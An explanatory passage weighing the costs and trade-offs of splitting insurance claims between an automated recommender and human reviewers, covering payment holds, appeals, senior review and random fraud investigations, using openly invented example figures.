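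The total is 439 hours, 106 more than before but 194 fewer than if people decided every claim. At £30 an hour, the extra work costs £3,180. If an average error costs £200, the new arrangement has to prevent 16 of the 340 errors that remained under the old one to cover that cost. These numbers are invented, and only a trial could show whether a real insurer would reach that target.

An insurer that holds large payments for a day has time to cancel them, but honest customers wait longer for their money. The delay helps only if, during that day, software or a person checks for problems such as a second claim for the same damage.

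Checking refusals takes the insurer 30 hours and mainly benefits customers. A reviewer who sees the machine's recommendation with quotations can work quickly, as the law students did, but may follow it too readily. Customers therefore still need a way to appeal.

When a claim is missing a fact, the machine has to identify which fact is missing, and it may get this wrong. A handler who only fills in that fact would not be exercising much judgement. Letting the handler see the file and make the decision takes more time, but gives them a chance to notice other problems.

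Claims that depend on a vague rule or involve conflicting aims go to senior reviewers, who are the most expensive staff. The senior reviewer sees the evidence without the machine's recommendation, and so loses its help when it is right. As reviewers gain experience, the insurer should test again whether to withhold the recommendation. If the reviewer's reasons become a rule for later claims, similar customers receive the same treatment, but a bad ruling also affects those claims. A manager still has to decide matters such as how much delay to accept in return for more checks.

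An investigation takes three times as long as the average hard claim used to, and some of the 150 suspected customers will be honest. Paying the undisputed part of a claim first reduces the harm to the honest ones, but the insurer may be unable to recover that money from a fraudster.

Separate routes also give a fraudster a reason to make a false claim look like an honest one with a missing receipt. Random investigations make this riskier. If the insurer investigates 1 in 20 such claims, a fraudster who submits 20 has a 64% chance of being investigated at least once. Most of the 30 customers the insurer picks will have done nothing wrong, but they will wait longer for their money.
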